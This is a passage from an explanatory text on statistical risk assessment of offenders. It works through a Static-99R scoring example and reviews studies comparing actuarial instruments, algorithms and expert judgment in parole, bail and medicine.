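| Age at release (18–34: 1; 35–39: 0; 40–59: −1; 60 or over: −3) | 42 | −1 |
| Has never lived with a partner for two years | True | 1 |
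| Conviction for non-sexual violence alongside the current offence | None | 0 |
| Earlier conviction for non-sexual violence | Assault | 1 |
| Earlier sexual offences (0 to 3 points) | One conviction | 1 |
| Four or more earlier sentencing dates | Three | 0 |
| Any conviction for a sexual offence without contact | Indecent exposure | 1 |
| Any victim outside the family | Yes | 1 |
| Any victim who was a stranger | Yes | 1 |
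| Any male victim | No | 0 |
| **Total** | | **5** |

The assessor needs an official record to score the criminal history items and normally cannot rely on Marsh's own account. Treatment doesn't affect the score. Phenix and colleagues tell assessors to follow the rules even when doing so "feels silly", because the published rates apply only to scores produced in the same way.

The assessor then looks up the score in the tables of the *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook* (Helmus, Lee and colleagues, 2021). For ordinary groups of men convicted of sexual offences, a score of 5 corresponds to a 12.8% chance of a new charge or conviction for a sexual offence within five years, and 18.8% within ten. This score puts Marsh in level IVa, "above average risk". About 85% of men score lower and 8% score higher. A later section takes up the harder question of what the 12.8% means for Marsh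 himself.

These rates come from a smooth curve fitted to the data, whereas Burgess simply counted the men at each score. If *p* is the five-year rate and *s* is the score, the published figures closely follow the equation

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.79 + 0.375*s*

Each extra point therefore multiplies the odds of reoffending by about 1.45. For Marsh, the right-hand side is about −1.92, which gives a predicted probability of reoffending of 12.8%. Fitting a curve uses data from the many men with middling scores to help estimate the risk at rare high scores. It also assumes that a point has the same effect everywhere on the scale, and too few men have high scores to test this well.

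Helmus and colleagues also project a 20-year chance of 23.4% for Marsh. Earlier research had found that the yearly risk of sexual reoffending falls in a regular way the longer a man goes without a new sexual offence. The developers used that pattern to extend the five-year and ten-year rates, then averaged the two results. A conviction for a non-sexual offence, such as theft, sets a man back 3.3 years on this schedule but does not cancel the whole reduction in risk.

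The workbook has a second table for groups with unusually high risks and needs. In that table, a score of 5 corresponds to a five-year rate of 21.2% instead of 12.8%. An assessor who puts Marsh in the wrong group will report the wrong rate even after scoring every item correctly.

The age item shows how developers correct an instrument. The original Static-99 gave a point to men under 25 and treated all older men alike. Most of the men in the samples used to build such instruments were well under 50, and offending declines with age, so the forecasts for older men were too high. *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (2011) reports new age weights based on data from 8,390 men in 24 samples. If Marsh were 61, he would score 3 and his five-year rate would be 6.5%.

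### Predicting violence, and items that can change

The VRAG, which predicts violence, used 12 items to place a person in one of nine risk categories. Its developers built it from the records of men assessed or treated at a maximum-security psychiatric hospital in Ontario. Scoring it required a full Psychopathy Checklist assessment, which takes a long time. The 2013 revision, the VRAG-R, uses only one of the checklist's four parts, the one on antisocial behaviour. Its developers also added an item on sexual offending and drew on a larger sample, which included most of the original men.

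*A Systematic Review of the Predictive Validity of the VRAG-R* (Au, Naeem and colleagues, 2026) pooled 15 studies of 3,932 people. The average AUC was 0.72 for violent reoffending, 0.71 for reoffending of any kind and 0.65 for sexual reoffending. The results for violence were consistent across studies, and the length of follow-up made little difference. But in two studies of violence inside psychiatric hospitals, the VRAG-R did not predict who would be violent.

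The reviewers rated all 15 studies at high risk of bias, mainly because of how researchers analysed and reported the data. The review shows that the VRAG-R ranks people fairly well, but it can't establish whether the percentages are accurate, because only two studies reported a statistical test of calibration. None of the studies took place in the United States, only one concentrated on women, and most participants were white. An American parole board would need local data before quoting a VRAG-R percentage.

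The Static-99R consists of static factors, and the VRAG-R mostly does too. The Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R) also covers factors that can change, such as work, money, housing, companions, drug use and attitudes. An assessor scores the items from an interview and the file, and the total is the number of items that count against the person. If Hale gave up heroin and kept the garage job, his LSI-R score would fall. Prison and probation staff in England and Wales use a similar tool, the Offender Assessment System (OASys). They rate a person's circumstances and problems, and formulas combine some of these ratings with age and criminal record to give percentage chances of violent and other reoffending within one and two years.

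Dynamic items let a probation officer see what to work on and whether anything has improved. They also take more judgment to score, so assessors can disagree about them more easily, and the person being assessed has more opportunity to create a good impression. To show that a falling score means a falling risk, researchers have to score people at least twice and find that those whose scores fell reoffended less than others who started at the same level. A study that scores everyone once cannot show this, even if its AUC is high.

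### Why simple sums do nearly as well

Critics objected almost immediately that Burgess had counted every fact equally, although some predict much better than others. Sheldon and Eleanor Glueck of Harvard, working at about the same time with records of some 500 men from a Massachusetts reformatory, weighted their items by predictive value. Vold then scored his Minnesota parolees both ways. The two sets of scores correlated .92, so weighting barely changed the men's ranking.

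In 1979 the psychologist Robyn Dawes made the general case for such equal or "unit" weights in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Part of the explanation is arithmetical. Take *k* items with the same spread, and suppose that each has a correlation of *r* with every other. Let *c* measure how unequal the weights are, as their standard deviation divided by their average. The correlation between the weighted total and the simple sum is then

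1 / √(1 + *c*²(1 − *r*) / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

Tripling the weight of five out of ten equally weighted items makes *c* equal to 0.5. If the items correlate .2 with one another, the totals before and after the change still correlate .97. Someone with a long criminal record tends to do badly on several items at once, so he will have a high total under almost any sensible weights. Even if the items were uncorrelated, the totals would correlate .89.

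The other part of the explanation is overfitting. When a researcher estimates the best weights from a sample, the estimates partly reflect accidents of that sample, so they will be less than ideal for the next group of prisoners. Unit weights avoid this problem because they aren't estimated. The researcher still has to choose relevant items and know whether each one raises or lowers the predicted risk, and simple addition doesn't protect against mistakes in either.

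Well-chosen weights usually improve prediction a little. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies and found that weighted formulas did best and unweighted sums somewhat worse. Bernard Kirby estimated the best weights from the records of 455 federal parolees, but his table was only slightly more efficient than one with arbitrary weights. Ohlin found that 12 items worked as well as Burgess's 21. The Static-99R mixes the two approaches. Most items are worth one point, but earlier sexual offences can add up to three, and age has a range of four points. The instrument also weights some facts indirectly. If a victim was a stranger to Marsh, he gets one point for that and normally a second because the victim was outside his family.

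### Machine learning

A machine-learning program can look for patterns that a sum of points misses. For example, drug use might help a great deal in predicting reoffending among young men and hardly at all among men over 50. But a short list of items leaves little for such a program to find. The ten items of the Static-99R can be answered in 4,096 ways, counting some combinations that cannot occur, and the instrument reduces these to 16 totals. To improve on the totals, a program would have to find that some men with a score of 5 are riskier than others with the same score. The developers calculated relative risk from data on 4,037 men, or about one for each set of answers, and most of those men did not reoffend. A program would find many apparent patterns in such data, but a large share would be due to chance.

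Older evidence supports the same conclusion. Grove and Meehl compared formulas that allow one item to change the effect of another with formulas that do not. Excluding one unusually large study, the more complicated formulas were correct about two percentage points more often.

Assessors use the STABLE-2007 to rate dynamic factors such as impulsiveness and hostility towards women. *Nodewise Predictability in Cross-Sectional Data Does Not Outperform Mechanical Totals* (Jonkers Both, Babchishin and colleagues, 2026) used ratings of 5,315 North American men to compare the simple total with a network model, which takes account of how the factors relate to one another. Over 300 random splits of the data, the total had an average AUC of 0.67 and the network model 0.50, no better than guessing. The result is evidence against this particular model, which used ratings from a single point in time.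 It is much weaker evidence about the methods people usually mean by machine learning, such as programs that combine hundreds of decision trees.

Machine learning has more scope when an agency holds detailed, constantly updated records. Michigan's Department of Corrections scheduled a pilot of this kind to begin on 1 December 2026 at some of its men's prisons. It developed the system with Recidiviz, a nonprofit technology organisation, to help decide each prisoner's security level. The system predicts violence inside prison, not reoffending after release, and it uses continuously updated data instead of information collected at set intervals. Cartwright (2026) reported in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that the department expects predictions of violence to become about 30 percent more accurate. In its announcement, the department doesn't explain how it calculated the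 figure, which information the system uses or whether staff can override the result. It also doesn't describe the system as AI, although Recidiviz says its wider platform uses AI.

The department did not explain its "30 percent" figure, which could mean several things. If the old method had an AUC of 0.60, a 30% increase would bring it to 0.78, a remarkable improvement. But if the department meant that the margin over guessing grew by 30%, the AUC would rise only to 0.63. The figure could also mean 30% fewer errors, or 30% more of the violent prisoners correctly identified. It is also unclear whether anyone tested the system on prisoners whose records were not used to build it. The pilot could answer these questions if the department publishes the accuracy of both methods for the same prisoners over the same months. Even then, a higher security level may prevent some of the violence that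 the system predicted, which would make correct predictions look wrong.

### Mistakes in scoring

A fixed rule produces consistent scores only if people apply it correctly. In audits of Static-99R score sheets, the most common mistake has been adding up the points wrongly, so Phenix and colleagues advise assessors to check the total at least twice or use a spreadsheet.

A more serious error is in the tally sheet at the back of their own manual, which reverses the scoring by giving a point to a man who has lived with a partner for two years and none to a man who has not. Under the manual's instructions, an assessor who has no information enters 0, as if the man had lived with a partner. The separate *Static-99R Coding Form* also has the item the right way round. An assessor who used the faulty sheet would give Marsh 4 points instead of 5 and report a five-year rate of 9.2% instead of 12.8%.

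When trained people score the same man independently, they usually agree well. Across 11 studies of the Static-99, agreement ranged from .84 to .95 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement was lower, around .60, between experts working for opposite sides in Texas hearings on whether to confine men after their sentences end. This fits the bias toward the hiring side that Murrie and colleagues found in their experiment.

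Careful work may also improve prediction. In a Canadian project, the Static-99R had an AUC of .80 for supervision officers who completed every assessment the researchers requested, and .68 for officers who sent in incomplete sets. Phenix and colleagues conclude that commitment to the assessment makes it more accurate. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't assign officers to the two groups, which may have supervised different kinds of men.

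### When developers test their own instruments

Developers tend to report better results than other researchers do. The developers of the original VRAG cite more than 60 successful replications with an average AUC of .72. A 2023 review by independent researchers pooled studies of forensic psychiatric patients and found an AUC of .69. The uncertainty around that estimate runs from .63 to .75, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The difference is clearer for the VRAG-R, which Au and colleagues found predicted sexual reoffending less well than it had in its developers' sample. In three studies that included only men convicted of sexual offences, the AUC was between .56 and .63, although the developers had recommended the VRAG-R as a replacement for an instrument designed for such men.

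Some of this decline is ordinary overfitting, which would occur even if the developers had no stake in the result. Developers may also train their assessors better and choose groups that suit the instrument. Selective publication can add to the problem. The pattern of results in the VRAG-R review suggested that some small studies with poor results may never have been published.

Developers can have a financial interest too. The Static-99R is free, but SAARNA, the Canadian non-profit society that maintains it, charges for training. The society advertised a two-day course in October 2026 for 350 Canadian dollars, taught by Maaike Helmus, the first author of the workbook. But developers are often the only people with the data and the motive to keep an instrument up to date. Helmus and colleagues' 2021 edition added samples from California and New Jersey and the first ten-year rates for ordinary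 groups. The new five-year rates were slightly lower than those of 2016. According to Palo Alto University's *Can Evaluators Be Confident in the Relative Risk Differences*, the change is unlikely to alter many decisions, because risk factors that the instrument leaves out matter much more.

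## How experts and instruments compare on the same cases

A parole board can't tell from an instrument's AUC alone whether to prefer the instrument to a psychologist, who might have ranked the same prisoners just as well. Since the 1920s, researchers have tested experts against rules on students, psychiatric patients, failing companies and offenders, and the experts have seldom done better. But many of the studies about crime were unfair to either the experts or the rules, so it matters how each study compared them.

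### What a fair comparison needs

The expert and the rule should assess the same people, because reoffending is easier to predict in some groups than in others. Most methods could pick out the likely reoffenders in a group that mixes teenage burglars with elderly fraudsters, but picking them out of 40 men with records like Martin Hale's is much harder. If researchers tested the rule on the mixed group and the psychologist on the 40 similar men, the rule would look better even if she were the more skilful forecaster.

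The rule should also have the same information as the expert, or less. Grove and Meehl accepted both arrangements in their review because any bias then favors the expert. Suppose Hale's psychologist has his file and an interview, while the rule uses only the file. Her extra information could explain why she did better than the rule, but not why she did worse. In most of the studies they reviewed, the clinician had all the information the rule used and more, and in none did the rule use more than the clinician had.

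Researchers must test the rule on new cases, since overfitting can make a poor rule look excellent. In a 1994 analysis by Mossman, whose figures Viljoen and colleagues reproduce, statistical rules for predicting violence had an average AUC of 0.89 among the people used to build them and 0.71 among new people. That 0.18 difference is larger than most gaps researchers have found between experts and rules.

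Finally, every expert has to make a forecast for every case. A psychologist who may answer "uncertain" can skip the prisoners who are hardest to predict, while the rule has to score them all. Grove and Meehl left out such comparisons. They kept a study if "maybe" clearly meant a middling risk and not a refusal to answer, and scored the answers 1 for yes, 2 for maybe and 3 for no.

### Burgess's psychiatrists and Meehl's tally

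Burgess's parole study of 1928, the earliest comparison known to Grove and Meehl, fell short on two of these points. Prison psychiatrists classed each man as likely to violate parole, unlikely to, or uncertain. Recht reports how often two of them were right, and compares them with a rule that predicted success for every man with at least ten points on Burgess's table:

| Forecaster | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting violation |
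|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Ten-point rule | 86% | 51% |

Grove and Meehl describe the result a little differently, saying that the psychiatrists were slightly more accurate than the rule about successes and markedly less accurate about failures. In Recht's figures, only one of the two psychiatrists was markedly less accurate than the rule about failures, and both were slightly less accurate about successes. The third psychiatrist, whom only Grove and Meehl mention, may explain some of the disagreement.

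The psychiatrists left a sizeable share of the men undecided, which should have improved their accuracy. The rule also had an advantage, because Burgess tested it on the same men he had used to build it. The percentages also depend on the cutoff he chose. If he had predicted violation only for men with six points or fewer, he would have been right about 76 of 110, or 69%, but his predictions of success would have been right only 77% of the time. Two forecasters who rank people equally well can have quite different percentages if one predicts violation more readily than the other, which is why later researchers preferred the AUC.

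By 1954 Meehl had found about 20 studies that compared clinical and actuarial prediction. He wrote that the actuarial rule had done at least as well as the clinician in all but one. The psychologist Quinn McNemar showed in 1955 that this one study had overstated its statistics, and Grove and Meehl count it as a draw.

Theodore Sarbin's 1943 study is typical of the better comparisons. College counsellors predicted the grades of incoming students using an interview, another interviewer's notes, several tests of ability, interests and personality, and an eight-page form about things like hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. An equation used only the student's aptitude test score and high school record, which the counsellors also had. Sarbin tested the equation on new students. The counsellors did about as well as the equation for women and significantly worse for men.

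Phyllis Wittman's 1941 study compared psychiatric staff with a 30-item scale at predicting how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale put about 81% of patients in the right one of five categories, compared with about 45% for the staff, by a weighted average of the figures that Grove and Meehl give. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions, some of them highly speculative, so the scale used much the same kind of material as the staff. Wittman chose the weights by judgment after reading earlier research. The staff also helped to decide how well each patient had done, which probably made their predictions look more accurate than they were.

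### The 136 studies

Meehl's book prompted many more comparisons. Grove and Meehl eventually gathered 136 studies, with 617 comparisons, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted a study in favor of one method only if the typical difference in that study was large enough to matter, roughly the difference between 50% and 60% accuracy. The rule was more accurate in 64 studies, the clinician in eight, and the two were about equal in the other 64.

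If the two methods were equally good, the 72 decisive studies should have split about evenly, but only eight favoured clinicians. Those eight had nothing obvious in common, such as a subject or a profession. Grove and Meehl attribute them to chance and to the clinicians' extra information. They concede that someone already inclined to favour clinicians could read the tally as evidence that experts do better in a few fields, but nobody had identified such a field and repeated the result. Experience and years of training made little difference to how clinicians fared against the rule.

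Grove, Zald and colleagues published the full analysis in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average, and did substantially better in between 33% and 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The advantage was consistent but not overwhelming, as clinicians did as well or better in 72 of the 136 studies. Grove and Meehl argue that a tie should favour the rule because rules are usually cheaper, but the cost depends on the instrument. Burgess's table took a clerk a few minutes, whereas the original VRAG needed a full assessment of psychopathy.

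A second large review, by Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, reached a similar result. Recht reports that, across 48 predictions, statistical methods did better in 52%, clinical judgment did better in 10%, and the two were about level in 38%. Palo Alto University's *What Do Recent Meta-Analyses Reveal About the Comparison of Structured Professional Judgment* reports that statistical methods were 13% more accurate overall, and 17% more accurate for violent or criminal behaviour. The second advantage is smaller than it sounds. It apparently corresponds to a result from just four studies that Viljoen and colleagues list as a difference of 0.17 standard deviations, and psychologists usually call a difference of 0.20 small. Ægisdóttir and colleagues wrote that the evidence for statistical methods was "not overwhelming".

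The two reviews also hint at when clinicians do badly. In the analysis by Grove and colleagues, clinicians fell further behind the rule when their only information was an interview. Ægisdóttir and colleagues found a smaller gap when clinicians knew the base rate.

It is less certain how much of this applies to parole. The legal scholar Sonja Starr objected in 2014 that most of these studies came from "wholly different contexts", such as medicine and business, and that the average advantage was not drastic. Indeed, each review included ten or fewer studies of offending, although hundreds of papers on risk assessment cite the two reviews. The rules in those few studies were also mostly equations that researchers had built for the purpose, so the studies are weak evidence about the instruments that prisons and courts use.

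### Predicting reoffending

In their 2007 review of men who had committed sexual offences, Hanson and Morton-Bourgon looked at actual instruments. They accepted an instrument's result only if researchers had tested it on people other than those used to build it. The assessors in every study made their ratings without knowing who had reoffended. The table below compares unaided judgment with empirical actuarial instruments designed to predict the outcome being measured. The 2007 values of *d* are converted to AUC in the same way as the earlier figures for sexual reoffending. The 2009 figures come from an update of the review and were converted by Viljoen and colleagues.

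| Type of reoffending | Instrument, 2007 | Unaided judgment, 2007 | Instrument, 2009 | Unaided judgment, 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.69 (*d* = .70) | 0.62 (*d* = .43) | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Violent, including sexual | 0.73 (*d* = .85) | 0.55 (*d* = .18) | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Any | 0.79 (*d* = 1.13) | 0.56 (*d* = .22) | 0.75 | 0.53 |

The gap is only six or seven pairs in every 100 for sexual reoffending, but 15 to 18 for violent reoffending and more than 20 for reoffending of any kind. The experts' violence figure for 2007 leaves out one unusually good result and is based on only the four remaining findings. Including that result would raise their AUC to about 0.58.

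The widest gaps may be partly due to how the review matched methods to outcomes. The table shows how well instruments predicted the offence they were designed for, but the review did not sort the experts' forecasts this way. If an expert was thinking about sexual offences and judged a man safe, her forecast could be counted as wrong because he later stole a car. Instruments are also less accurate when used for a different outcome. Those designed for sexual reoffending had an AUC of about 0.65 when researchers used them to predict reoffending of any kind, which was still better than the experts' result but well below the 0.79 of instruments designed to predict general reoffending.

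The experts in the review were also at a disadvantage because almost none had access to an actuarial instrument or knew much about the research on what predicts reoffending. Their assessments of sexual risk were made between 1970 and 1998, half of them before about 1984, and did not become more accurate over those years. A psychologist trained today would know that a stranger victim and a long record of sexual offences are signs of higher risk, and might do better even without scoring an instrument. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon noted that there was little research on assessors as they now work.

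Rules also predicted better than clinicians in other reviews of offending, by varying amounts. James Bonta and colleagues (1998) found AUCs of 0.65 for statistical models and 0.55 for clinicians when predicting violence by offenders with mental disorders. Laura Guy's 2008 review of reoffending of any kind found 0.67 for actuarial instruments and 0.58 for unaided judgment. The gap was narrowest in Mossman's 1994 analysis of violence, at 0.71 for rules and 0.67 for clinicians, after he excluded rules that nobody had tested on new people.

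### What was wrong with the older studies

These averages all compare experts and instruments on different people. Hanson and Morton-Bourgon took their figures for instruments from one set of studies and their figures for experts mostly from another, and Guy, Bonta and Mossman did the same. The studies of instruments may have had longer follow-up periods or more varied groups, and either could account for part of the instruments' lead.

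In their 2021 review, Viljoen and colleagues examined the 46 underlying studies of unaided judgment, which covered 11,174 people, and judged that 89% of the studies had a high risk of bias. Only 12 studies compared experts with a risk assessment tool on the same sample. Nine more compared experts with a statistical model built for research, and the other 25 did not test any structured method.

Only about a third of the studies had recorded an expert's explicit opinion of risk. In 19 studies, or 41%, researchers had inferred the opinion from a legal decision, such as a recommendation for release. Such a decision may not reflect any forecast, since a judge may send someone to prison because he deserves it or release him because the jail is full. Another 12 studies used other substitutes, such as the patient's general outlook or whether he had finished treatment. All these substitutes add noise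 to the experts' supposed forecasts and so tend to make experts look less accurate than they are.

The direct comparisons also had weaknesses. A Danish study of 2007 compared the Static-99 with expert assessments of 121 men who had committed sexual offences, and followed them for about 16 years. Researchers coded the experts' opinions from old pretrial reports. A Dutch study of 120 psychiatric patients used the decision to discharge them as the expert judgment. A Swedish study of children with behaviour problems came closer to a fair test by using a risk rating on a ten-point scale, but it had only 76 children. Most of the 12 studies compared the two methods' results without testing whether the difference was larger than chance would produce.

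Experts faced a further disadvantage because their opinions usually had consequences. In 84% of the studies, they assessed offenders as part of their work, whereas researchers always scored the structured tools for research alone. Suppose Hale's psychologist warns that he will rob someone if he returns to heroin. The parole board orders weekly drug tests, he stays clean, and he robs nobody. Her warning may have prevented the robbery, but a researcher will record it as a false alarm. If a research assistant scores the same file years later, the score cannot affect the outcome because nobody acts on it.

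Some flaws in the studies favoured the experts, and others favoured the rules. In four studies the clinicians had results from standardised tests, so their judgment was not wholly unstructured. The reviewers faulted ten studies for their handling of structured predictions. Nine of these used statistical models, the type of rule most prone to overfitting, and most of the nine did not test the models on a new sample.

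These errors can't be added up to show how large the true gap was. Viljoen and colleagues concluded that the older evidence did not meet the standards that medical researchers apply to prognostic tests. They still expected better studies to find the tools more accurate, and set out to test this.

### The direct comparisons

For their 2025 meta-analysis, Viljoen and colleagues kept only studies that directly compared a risk assessment tool with unstructured judgment. They registered their methods in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to pick the analysis that gives the answer they want. The 31 studies provided 169 results.

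The instruments' lead over the experts was statistically significant for violent, sexual and general offending. It remained after the researchers allowed for the risk of bias, and it held across different populations, settings and ways of measuring reoffending. Comparing both methods on the same cases removes the most serious objection to the older averages, that they compared experts and instruments on different people.

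With tens of thousands of judgments, researchers can detect a statistically significant difference that is too small to change many parole decisions, so significance shows which method is more accurate but not by how much. The tools' advantage in this analysis is also for their total scores. An assessor who fills in a structured tool and then gives her own summary rating is using a different method, which the section after next covers.

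### Lay people against COMPAS

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published an experiment comparing people with no special training to COMPAS, a commercial instrument that American courts use. They recruited participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant read short descriptions of 50 real defendants and predicted whether they would reoffend. The participants were about as accurate as COMPAS, and this result seemed to undercut the case for instruments.

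Scientific American reported that the study drew a great deal of attention, partly because it contradicted the accepted view that rules nearly always beat unaided judgment. The study also raised the question of whether courts should pay for COMPAS, whose maker publishes little about how it works, if strangers on the internet could do as well after reading a few facts.

Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues replied in 2020 that participants in the experiment had learned immediately after each prediction whether they were right, which nobody does in practice. Participants who began by expecting nearly everyone to reoffend could see that many did not, and adjust. By the fiftieth defendant, they could also have noticed which facts went with reoffending. When Lin and colleagues ran a new experiment without this feedback, risk assessment tools significantly outperformed the participants.

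Dyevre and Shahvaroughi agree with Lin and colleagues on this point, and note that another study without immediate feedback, by Biswas and colleagues in 2020, also found that people were considerably less accurate. Researchers who had worked on the original study contested the new results, according to Scientific American. But the two experiments are compatible, and together they suggest that people can learn to predict reoffending about as well as a simple instrument if they are told straight away whether each prediction was right, and do worse without that feedback.

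Experiments like these often pay participants more for lower Brier scores. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, with an offence counting as 1 and no offence as 0. If someone puts Hale's chance of violence at 35% and he commits no violent offence, the score is 0.35², or about 0.12. If he does commit one, it is 0.65², or about 0.42. Paying people this way encourages them to state the probability they believe, which paying them by the number of right answers does not.

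These experiments were unlike a courtroom because the participants were not judges or psychologists, and they saw the same short list of relevant facts for every defendant. This isolates the step of combining information, as Meehl wanted, and so makes the comparison fair. But a judge also has to read police reports and victims' statements, and listen to lawyers who disagree. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite the argument of Sharad Goel and colleagues that a short list of useful facts makes human forecasts more accurate than they would be in real conditions. A judge might, however, see something important that is missing from the list. The experiments cannot show which of these effects matters more.

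### Bail judges and missing outcomes

In studies of real judges, the judges see all the information available in court, but they make decisions rather than forecasts. Researchers also face the selective labels problem, which is that they can check for new crimes only among defendants who were released, because they can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done.

Researchers can estimate how many jailed defendants would have committed a crime by assuming they would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, but the estimate can be too low if the judge knew something that the record leaves out. Suppose 100 defendants have the same record. A judge releases 60 of them, and 12, or 20%, commit a crime. Applying the same rate to the 40 in jail gives an estimate of eight. But suppose she jailed those 40 because she had heard them threaten a witness, and 18 of them would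 have committed a crime. The estimate would then make her look needlessly strict, and a rule that released all 100 would appear to result in 20 of them committing a crime instead of 30. If she jailed the 40 because she was tired and irritable, the estimate of eight might be about right. Researchers cannot tell from the records alone why she jailed them.

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac made an assumption of this kind in 2024, when they estimated what would have happened if judges in Virginia had always followed an instrument that recommended some people for alternatives to prison. They tentatively concluded that fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have been slightly higher.

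Jon Kleinberg and colleagues handled the problem better in a 2018 study of bail. The law there told judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or be rearrested, which made a decision to jail someone closer to a forecast. Cases reached judges at random, so each judge saw much the same mix of defendants, but some judges were much more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use people released by lenient judges to estimate how those jailed by stricter judges would have behaved.

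Suppose Judge Adams releases 90 of every 100 defendants and Judge Baker releases 80. Researchers know what happened to all 90 people whom Adams released. They have an algorithm pick the ten it rates as most dangerous, treat those ten as if they had been jailed, and compare the crimes committed by the other 80 with those committed by the 80 people whom Baker released. Both groups are the same size and come from similar defendants, so if the algorithm's group committed fewer crimes, the algorithm chose its extra ten better than Baker did. The comparison uses only people who were released, so researchers don't have to guess what a jailed person would have done. It can't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jailed, so for them Kleinberg and colleagues tested a range of assumptions about what the judges might have seen.

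Their algorithm combined many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. The simulation suggested that following the algorithm's recommendations could cut crime by up to 24.7%, or jailing by up to 41.9%, and could also reduce racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The figures are upper limits that assume every judge does exactly what the algorithm recommends.

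The judges in the study released defendants whose risk the algorithm put at 75% almost as often as those it put at 48%. Stricter judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. The judges also gave too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people whose latest charge was minor and to treat low-risk people as dangerous if the latest charge was serious.

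Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data in 2024 with weaker assumptions about what the judges were trying to achieve. He estimated that at least 20% of them made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions with an algorithm's where those mistakes occurred led to better results. Whether replacing every decision also improved results depended on how one weighs crimes against unnecessary jailing.

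### Where experts do as well

Judges have also outperformed an instrument. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) examined the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a nine-factor points scale that many American courts use before trial. The judges in their study could release a defendant on a signed promise to return, or demand a small or large sum of cash. The PSA's recommendations misclassified more people than judges working alone did. They also produced more false positives for reoffending, so following them would have meant demanding cash from more people who were not going to reoffend. The data come from a trial of what happens when judges see the score, which a later section discusses.

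The PSA result does not contradict the one from Kleinberg and colleagues, because the two rules are so different. Kleinberg and colleagues fitted a flexible program to a large set of records from the setting where they tested it, while the PSA is a short points-based checklist meant for use in many places. Evidence that judges do worse than a purpose-built algorithm gives a court little reason to expect that its judges will do worse than the instrument it has bought.

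The most striking recent evidence for experts comes from medicine. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians with statistical models for predicting how patients would fare. The models had a median AUC of 0.73 and the clinicians 0.71, and the middle half of results ran from 0.62 to 0.81 for both. Of the 124 usable comparisons, which came from 29 of the studies, 47% showed no significant difference, 25% favoured the models and 28% favoured the clinicians.

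That differs sharply from Grove and Meehl's review, in which rules beat clinicians by 64 to eight. Some of the difference may come from how results were counted, since a single study could contribute many of the 124 comparisons. The evidence is also no better than in criminal justice, with 39 of the 41 studies at high risk of bias. But doctors might be better forecasters than parole psychologists, because a hospital doctor often learns within days whether a patient recovered and can see signs of illness that nobody has entered in the records. A doctor's forecast may even help bring about the outcome it predicts, if patients who seem unlikely to survive receive less treatment.

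The models were better calibrated, though only four studies compared the two methods on this. If psychologists are also less well calibrated than models, a parole board could trust a psychologist's judgment that Hale is riskier than another prisoner, but should be wary of any percentage she gives.

*Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence* argues that it is too simple to call modern instruments more accurate than clinicians. Palo Alto University cites a 2012 review of 73 samples in which 41% of the people classed as high risk by violence instruments later committed a violent offence, compared with Monahan's figure of one in three for clinicians. The two figures come from groups with different base rates, so comparing them doesn't show which method is more accurate. But most of the people these instruments classed as high risk committed no recorded violence, and the same complaint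 had been made about psychiatrists' predictions.

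## Why a fixed rule does well, and the conditions it needs

There are two main explanations for why rules usually match or beat experts, and neither is enough by itself. The psychological explanation is that people given the same facts often reach different conclusions and respond to things unrelated to reoffending. The mathematical explanation is that the usual ways of scoring forecasts favour anyone who states the reoffending rate of people with the same recorded facts, which is what an actuarial instrument estimates.

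### Inconsistent judgment

Magistrates in Harris County, Texas, often disagreed on similar bail cases. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, analysed 22,361 decisions by 21 magistrates on whether to release a defendant without cash bail. Similar cases got the same decision 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided them, and about 55% of the time when different magistrates did. One pair of magistrates disagreed in 94% of cases involving defendants aged 24 or younger. The matched cases weren't identical, so some of the variation may have been justified, and the study doesn't show which magistrates were right.

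Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested whether experts would be more accurate without their inconsistency. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate 861 psychiatric patients from neurotic to psychotic, using only the 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted an equation that predicted the psychologist's own ratings from those scores. He didn't use the patients' actual diagnoses, so each equation captured only how that psychologist usually weighed the scores. Yet 25 of the 29 equations matched the diagnoses better than the psychologists' own ratings did. When Goldberg built the equations from a tenth of the cases and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

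Suppose Martin Hale's psychologist normally treats heroin use as a serious warning sign, but is tired one afternoon and gives it little thought. An equation fitted to her past forecasts would give heroin its usual weight. It would also repeat any mistake she makes regularly, and miss any insight that depends on an unusual combination of facts. Goldberg gives a formula for the equation's advantage over the expert, measured as a difference in correlation with the truth:

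*G* *Rₑ*(1 − *Rₛ*) − *C* √(1 − *Rₑ*²) √(1 − *Rₛ*²)

Here *Rₑ* is how well the best weighted sum of the facts predicts the outcome, *Rₛ* is how well a weighted sum predicts the expert's judgments, and *G* is how closely the two sums agree. *C* measures whether the expert's departures from her usual weights contain insight. For the typical psychologist, inconsistency lowered the correlation with the outcome by about .07 and insight raised it by about .05. The equation therefore did slightly better than the psychologist, with a correlation of .31 compared with .28.

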